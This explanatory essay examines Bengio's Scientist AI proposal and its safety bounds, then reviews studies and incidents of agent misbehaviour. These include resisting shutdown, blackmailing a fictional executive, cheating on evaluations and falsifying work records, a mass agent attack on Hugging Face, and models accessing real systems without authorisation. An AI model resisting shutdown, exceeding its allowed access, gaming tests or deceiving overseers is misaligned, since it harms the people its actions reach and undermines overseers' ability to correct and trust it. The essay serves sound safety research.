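The advertisement has raised the probability that Zelvex works only from 10% to 15%. In a trial, patients on Zelvex had fewer migraines than patients on a dummy pill. If such a result has an 80% chance when a pill works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, the probability rises to 74%.

Applying Bayes' rule to all the records gives probabilities called the Bayesian posterior. These also depend on a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. In this design, the prior favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. The training penalty would be zero only if every answer matched the posterior. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarises the change as asking what is probably true instead of what a human would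 say next.

Before a user sees the 74%, separate code checks for harm. It gets two probabilities of a specified harm from the Predictor, one if the code releases the answer and one if it doesn't. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by more than a threshold, such as 0.5. Suppose the harm is that a patient goes to hospital after combining Zelvex with a heart drug. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of this from 1% to 1.1%, the log-odds would rise by 0.10, and the code would release the answer. If the probability would rise to 3%, the log-odds would rise by 1.12, and the code would withhold it. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't always true in an emergency.

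The same separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, would carry out any other action, such as searching for a newer trial. People could read the Scaffold's goals in its code. This revives Karnofsky's idea of a fixed procedure for reporting what a program has calculated, in a form that might work for a neural network.

### Training that ignores consequences

The most important rule is that, in training, developers may penalise the Predictor for departing from the posterior but may never reward or select it for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It excludes reinforcement learning based on real-world results.

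The rule also excludes some practices that look harmless. Developers often save several versions of a model and keep the best. Under this rule, they could compare versions only on the fixed training data. They could not compare how accurate each version's forecasts were after release, because a forecaster that caused a bank run by predicting one would look accurate. A company would also break the rule if it dropped a version because customers preferred another, which makes the rule demanding for a commercial product.

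The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, it would learn to answer questions such as "If the system announced a 90% chance of a bank run, how likely would a run be?" Later datasets can include events after release as ordinary records, but those events can't feed back into the training run that produced the answers.

The paper also defines the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide which of two otherwise identical towns gets a factory. Swapping the towns' names throughout the future would leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Consequence-invariant training has to treat a Predictor and its name-swapped copy alike, so it can't favour Predictors that help one particular town.

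An example in the paper shows what this condition prevents and what it allows. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the announced forecast affects which way it goes. A Predictor that obeyed the symmetry could not steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 would need an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it was. The symmetry therefore prevents steering towards an outcome only if that outcome has an equally likely counterpart.

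Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself obeys the symmetry. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training also obeyed it, and that they haven't worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training could also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit the chance of this, the paper starts by defining "dangerous" in terms of a harmful event people choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it with the harm check in place would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers.

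Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training penalty. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

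Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of the bands' shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

Here are two invented cases with two bands each:

| | Reassuring case | Empty case |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share of the high-penalty band, before and after training | 1 in a billion, then 5 in a billion | 1 in a billion, no change |
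| Dangerous share of the low-penalty band, before and after training | 1 in a trillion, then 10 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion, then 1 in 100 |
| R_shell | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| C_bad | 10 | 10¹⁰ |
| Bound | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

In the reassuring case, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 100 million. In the empty case, the theorem gives an upper bound of 10 on the probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If training ended in the low-penalty band, the real chance would be 1%, which is far too high for a system that might escape human control.

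The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the argument that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate either one in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

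However, a neural network's errors are rarely independent, and one simple flaw can cause all of them. For example, a Predictor that gave every question the same probability would estimate that no message added any harm, so the check would approve every message at any threshold above zero. Networks with random weights often give nearly constant answers. The dangerous share might be large in the band where those networks fall, and the worst band determines R_shell.

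No developer would release a Predictor that bad. An appendix to the paper also gives a version of the bound that treats each band separately, so bands that training has moved past hardly count. It limits a band's dangerous share to *e* raised to the power *T* − *S*. *S* grows with the number of questions that the Predictor can answer, and *T* is a sum of corrections, including one for training. If *S* were 100 and *T* were 30, the share would be at most *e*⁻⁷⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Bengio and colleagues expect *S* to be much larger than *T*, because a harmful plan involves only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. But they accept that *S* could fall sharply if the harmful errors were of a kind that barely increased the training penalty.

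They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation. They also give a simpler result that doesn't require a small C_bad. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the harm check, the Predictor is too. This doesn't show that a Predictor with a realistic amount of training is safe.

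### A planner inside the Predictor

Training could produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal, even if the developers asked only for predictions. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose its outputs for the results they bring about, because such systems are more general than collections of rules. A commenter replied that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones, which doesn't involve putting an agent in a box and asking it for forecasts.

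Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. A hidden planner would still have to give many false answers that fit together, and training doesn't reward this. They also expect the Explainer's statements to reveal a planner that reasons in words, because developers can read those statements and the Predictor assigns each one a probability.

However, if a hidden planner lied in answer to only one question in a million, its average penalty would barely change. The paper therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which helps if those questions resemble the ones on which the planner would lie.

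The most serious possibility is that training favours planners indirectly. Training rewards accuracy, so if the most accurate networks contain a planner, it would tend to select them even though it doesn't favour harm. Some of those planners might have goals that extend beyond the next answer. C_bad would then be large, and consequence invariance doesn't rule this out.

Researchers could investigate this without building a superintelligence. The paper suggests comparing Predictors with similar penalties and testing whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the weight updates, predicts which ones are dangerous. A strong link would suggest that C_bad is large. Finding many dangerous Predictors among those with similar penalties would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none wouldn't confirm it, because training might still favour dangerous Predictors that are too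 rare for a search to find.

### Forecasts that come true

Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if announced, as 10%, 60% and 90% would in the earlier bank-run example. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor works out what would follow from each announcement, but the Scaffold chooses which forecast to announce. It follows a published rule, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm, which in that example would presumably be 10%.

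Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a different rule in March: ignore consequences and pick, for instance, the forecast that commits least about the future. That forecast would probably be 60%, a much worse result for the bank's customers. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that asking an oracle to choose the prediction that is better for humanity raises the same alignment question as letting an AI act directly on the world. People can inspect the rule if it is in readable code, but they still have to write a good one.

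The method also needs accurate answers about announcements that the system never makes. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem.

### Knowledge the system doesn't report

A model might contain information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a system predicts the readings in a power station and has learned to recognise a broken thermometer. If it is asked whether the reactor is too hot, it might answer as the operators would, because it learned to predict their reports. Researchers call the problem of extracting this hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge".

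Separating claims from facts is partly meant to solve this. An engineer could ask the Predictor for the probability that the reactor is too hot, as well as the probability that an operator would say so. But the two questions might come to mean the same thing, because for most statements outside mathematics and laboratory science, the data contain only what people said. "Zelvex works" could end up meaning "experts would conclude that Zelvex works", since both fit nearly all the same records.

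Bengio and colleagues answer that a statement has to fit its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, as well as any measurements, and that the ordinary meaning will usually explain all these most simply. Their argument is plausible where measurements sometimes prove experts wrong, because the two meanings then lead to different predictions. It is less convincing for subjects where nobody finds out whether the experts are right. The paper suggests testing a trained system with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone claimed.

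They admit that their design only partly solves the problem, since a network might contain information that can't be put into words. They argue that their safety bound doesn't depend on a full solution, because concealed knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to coordinated false answers.

### Approximating an impossible calculation

Exact Bayesian inference over every statement in natural language is far beyond any computer. Bengio and colleagues reply that an approximation will make errors, but errors alone don't give the system a reason to try to influence the world. They would allow for the errors by adding safety margins and having the system withhold answers when uncertainty is large.

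This approach addresses the problem of hidden goals better than the problem of usefulness. A system that withheld most answers about new drugs would be safe but would do little to help anyone developing them. The posterior also depends on the data. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is poisonous, a perfect calculation could still rate it as harmless, and the harm check would approve it.

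### What remains to be built and tested

The paper covers only hidden goals that arise within the Predictor. It leaves out misuse of an honest Predictor, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, interactions among Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.

Misuse would be easy without restrictions. The 2025 proposal already warned that a user could turn the system into an agent, much as Tallinn's master program would have done with Karnofsky's tool. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a public version would need only two main limits, one allowing only factual questions and the other blocking questions about how agents would behave. The second would stop a user from asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, but it would also block many legitimate questions, such as how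 a rival company will respond to a price cut.

Much of the system exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They argue that a Predictor could learn everything a language model does from the same text, using similar networks and computing power, but they haven't tested this. Developers also can't save money by starting from an existing language model, because the argument depends on training the Predictor only on contextualized data.

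LawZero's *Research* page lists no results from a trained Predictor. The experiments it does list are on ordinary language models, which were good at detecting when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Outside criticism of the July argument itself is also hard to find, so most of the objections above are older ones that its authors anticipated. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI's first job will be to check other companies' agents.

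The 2025 proposal requires the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that face strong competitive pressure and have far more money.

### Agents built on the Predictor

Bengio first presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents, though it could also serve as a guardrail for them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". In such a system, the Scaffold or a separate agent would propose actions, and the Predictor would estimate their results and block the harmful ones. The July paper acknowledges that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't.

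This supports much of Gwern's economic argument, since a system that only answers questions evidently isn't enough for what people want from AI. But it doesn't show that intelligence requires goals. A Predictor could supply most of the system's knowledge without having goals, much as Barak imagined with his forklift, while the system's goal stayed in code that people could read and change.

Readable goals can still be badly chosen. The harm check needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues write that defining it well enough to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say the definition needn't be perfect for their theorem, which concerns a Predictor that isn't searching for gaps in it. An agent searches for gaps when it keeps proposing actions after an automated check blocks one, as Claude Code does, even if it has no wish to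 deceive anyone. If the check wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, an agent that tries 100 of them independently has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

In Carlsmith's terms, a capable system that used the Predictor's knowledge of power to make plans would count as an APS system, whichever component held the goal. The design would then be a way to build agents that don't seek power, and would no longer make the agency premise false. It would bear instead on Carlsmith's third premise, that such agents are much harder to build than agents that do seek power. If a working Predictor halved his probability for that premise, and the companies building the most capable agents adopted the design, his overall estimate would also halve, to about 2.6%.

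## Fourth point of difference: what the behaviour of present AI agents shows

Bengio designed the Predictor to avoid goals that training might create by accident. Researchers can already look for such goals in existing agents, which have blackmailed fictional executives, kept working after an order to shut down, and broken into real companies' systems during tests.

These cases have several competing explanations. An agent might have a lasting goal, such as staying in operation, that it brings to every task. It might be imitating a kind of character from its training text or another agent whose work it has just read. It might be pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for anything else. Or it might have made an ordinary mistake. The standard argument depends on agents having goals that last long enough to make resisting correction worthwhile. Careless pursuit of a task could also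 do great harm, but people would have a better chance of stopping it.

### Orders to shut down

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to see each new problem, and partway through, the researchers asked it to shut itself down. They counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

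Those rates are high, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reads most of the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also points out that the task involved no significant harm. A model that finishes some maths problems after a request to stop has disobeyed, but that doesn't show it would hurt anyone to avoid being shut down.

The models also had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment and suspected that the models were putting the task first. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

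This counts against a survival drive, because a system that wanted to stay on would presumably still want to after reading a clearer instruction. It doesn't make the original behaviour harmless. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command despite explicit instructions not to. Most people would take such an instruction to mean that they should allow the shutdown even if the maths was unfinished.

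Clearer instructions don't always work this well. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned against it. Unclear rules could therefore explain about three quarters of the cheating, but not the quarter that continued under an explicit ban.

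### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the AI learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to the company's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to engage in harmful acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic concluded that this behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". It knew of no similar case in real use.

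Strategic reasoning makes it unlikely that the blackmail was an ordinary mistake, but the model could still have been imitating fiction. In many stories, a character discovers a secret about a powerful person just when the secret becomes useful. A model that has learned to continue such stories could write a clever blackmail letter without having had any goal before the story began. In Drexler's terms, that would be contingent agency, with no foundational drive behind it, though the executive would still receive the letter.

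Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words, though she might just have named the water and then the bird. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs.

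Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, omit control conditions, describe models too freely in mental terms, and rarely state what would count as evidence against scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and found that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model can do so when pushed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so unprompted.

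Researchers can separate some of the explanations by adding a control condition in which nobody plans to shut the model down. Suppose a model blackmails the executive in 40 of 100 runs when it faces shutdown. If it also does so in 38 of 100 control runs, the threat explains very little, and the model is probably continuing the story the scenario sets up. If it does so in only 2 control runs, the threat explains most of the blackmail. Even then, the model might be writing what a threatened character would do, so researchers would also need scenarios that look less like stories.

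The ape comparison works better against claims about motives than against claims about danger. The importance of Nim's signs depended on whether they were language, but blackmail by an AI matters whatever produced it. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously, which is why they want better experiments. They also give reasons to think scheming is possible in principle, including that training text is full of human schemes.

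### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, while a system that is merely unreliable should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks at least 30 times each and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. If the right answer is 10 and we measure error as the average squared distance from it, three invented models compare as follows:

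| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 fails the way a system with the wrong goal would. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 is wrong just as often and by just as much, but its errors have no consistent direction.

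Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this calculation to Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were less consistent, though about as accurate. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about its own disconnection, it gave a different response nearly every time.

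Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks learned the location of the lowest point faster than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

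Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their results are good evidence against the assumption that greater capability automatically makes a system more single-minded. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 50 to 3 and variance from 50 to 7, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 70%.

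Scattered results also don't show that a system has no goal. An archer with a shaky arm can aim at one target and still scatter arrows across the field. The tasks had correct answers that training had presumably rewarded, but Hägele and colleagues say that if developers specify the training objective badly, the consistent part of the error could come to dominate as models improve. For example, a scorer that can't detect cheating on a test rewards it every time.

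Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistent part of the error roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging nine would cut its variance from 9 to 1. An agent usually can't do this with actions it can't undo. Agents in a group might still correct one another's slips by sharing results and dividing the work, which would make the group more persistent than any of its members.

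### Motives in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, studied the messages and the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work.

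The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test. They worked together to find a general way to get a passing score. The attack grew out of that effort, and METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one judged it malicious and refused.

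Careless pursuit of the task explains much better than an ordinary mistake why hundreds of agents worked in one direction for days. Each agent had to pass, the legitimate route was often closed, and the scorer decided who passed. But some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest, which an agent that cared only about its own task shouldn't do. This may be partly because some of them believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose.

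The incident also suggests a possible lasting goal. Reinforcement learning could have given the agents a general tendency to seek high scores. Agents with different tasks did share this aim in July, but they were all taking the same test, so the incident can't show whether they would have had it in a job that nobody was scoring.

The agents also tried to deceive the scorer. They wrongly believed it would read the records of their work, and they researched ways to falsify those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent that can falsify a record to pass a test could do the same to avoid correction, though the falsifications don't mean that these agents were hiding a long-term plan from people.

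METR's account of motives is provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also relied on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may leave out what mattered most.

Imitation probably helped the attack to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance and included comparison groups, which answers two of the complaints about earlier work:

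| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% on a new problem |
| An empty record on an earlier problem | 32% on a new problem |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying can't explain all of the cheating, because a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they had nobody to copy. But Vaid's results show that a habit can carry over to a new problem without any prior goal. Someone who observed only the new problem might easily mistake that habit for a lasting goal.

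### Recklessness in Claude's incidents

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. In July 2026 Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

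The September assessment attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed other copies of the model the evidence it had encountered, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but seldom did so while working on the task.

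The researchers then replayed parts of the incident, adding signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. When they added a plain statement that the target was real, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

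In another set of replays, the model stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded, immediately before its next step, which systems were within the task. It stopped only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder, and never without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has already been continuing.

Careless pursuit of the task fits this behaviour best. A strong lasting goal is difficult to reconcile with it, since one sentence from a person was usually enough to interrupt it. It isn't an ordinary mistake either, because better evidence changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. This offers limited reassurance to anyone who relies on instructions to control an agent, because the effect of the instruction faded quickly.

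The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In the original run, an internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most replays.

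Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to conceal what they had done. It was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. One of Anthropic's results complicates the finding about concealment, because Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its replies when researchers presented the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

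The finding also doesn't extend to Claude's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic left out a separate case from AISI's tests and planned to assess it later. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents in those tests took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also describes signs of deception. An agent might deceive someone just to finish its task, so deception alone doesn't establish that it has a lasting goal, but it makes such a goal harder to rule out.

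### Capability or training

AISI found no tendency for more capable models to cheat more in its own cybersecurity tests, which suggests that greater capability doesn't lead to cheating by itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates for the five models, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI concludes that training methods substantially influence cheating. The models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning, and when asked later, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

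The security startup Gray Swan found much larger differences on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, its test has 25 scenarios, and it repeats each variant five times. In one, an agent that had to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Figures for several models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives others:

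| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models in the world and cheated least, so high capability doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. Training may explain part of its low rate, but a more capable model also faces fewer tasks that it can't complete honestly. Suppose one model can't honestly complete 60% of its tasks, another can't complete 4%, and both cheat on half of the tasks they can't complete. Their cheating rates will be 30% and 2%, although they are equally prone to cheat on such tasks. A fairer comparison would use tasks that no model could complete honestly. A low cheating rate might also mean that a model recognised the test,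 or cheated in ways that the scorer missed.

Comparing models of similar ability gives more direct evidence for the influence of training. Anthropic recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates in a real system could be higher or lower.

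Training can also have the opposite effect. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misalignment. This suggests that a developer who accidentally rewards cheating may create a tendency broader than cheating itself. The agency premise is more plausible if such tendencies spread easily, even if nobody has found an agent with a fixed goal.

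Complaints from ordinary users mostly point to careless pursuit. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.6% as unauthorised access, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. Users would easily notice an agent that rewrote too many files, but they would probably not notice, and so could not report, one that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

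### Observations that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments and incidents shows an agent pursuing one outcome of its own across unrelated tasks and against clear instructions. Few of them could have, because each looked at one kind of task. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the circumstances:

| Explanation | On an unrelated task | After a clear instruction to stop | Over many repeated runs |
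|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | The agent works towards the same outcome | It complies when that costs the goal little | It reaches the same outcome by different routes |
| Imitation | Its behaviour follows the new examples and roles | It does what the role suggests | It behaves similarly until the examples change |
| Careless pursuit | It overreaches towards the new task's result | It usually stops, perhaps not for long | It overreaches mostly when the permitted route fails |
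| Ordinary mistake | It shows no pattern | It stops if it had misunderstood | It fails in different ways |

A change to the shutdown experiment would distinguish a goal of survival from a goal of finishing the task. In the original version, a model had to stay on to finish the problems. Researchers could tell it in half the runs that another system will finish them after it shuts down. If the model blocked shutdown in 90% of ordinary runs but only 5% of the runs with a replacement, it was probably trying to get the problems finished. If it blocked shutdown in 90% of both, and did the same while translating a letter or booking a flight, that would be strong evidence that it had a goal of staying on.

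A similar experiment could test for a general goal of earning high scores. Researchers would give agents many unrelated jobs, tell them truthfully that nobody will score the results, and give them access to a scoring program. Carelessness alone would not explain an agent that kept trying to influence the program even when this made its work worse. The researchers would also have to clear the agents' memory before each job, because Vaid's agents carried cheating from one problem to the next after seeing it once.

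A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have recognised that it was being tested. Incidents in real use avoid that problem but have no control group. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate, ideally with independent researchers, how training and deployment produced the motives behind the most serious ones. Developers could then retrain a model without the training exercises that had rewarded the behaviour. If it still pursued the same outcome on unrelated tasks, a shortcut learned from those exercises could not explain why.
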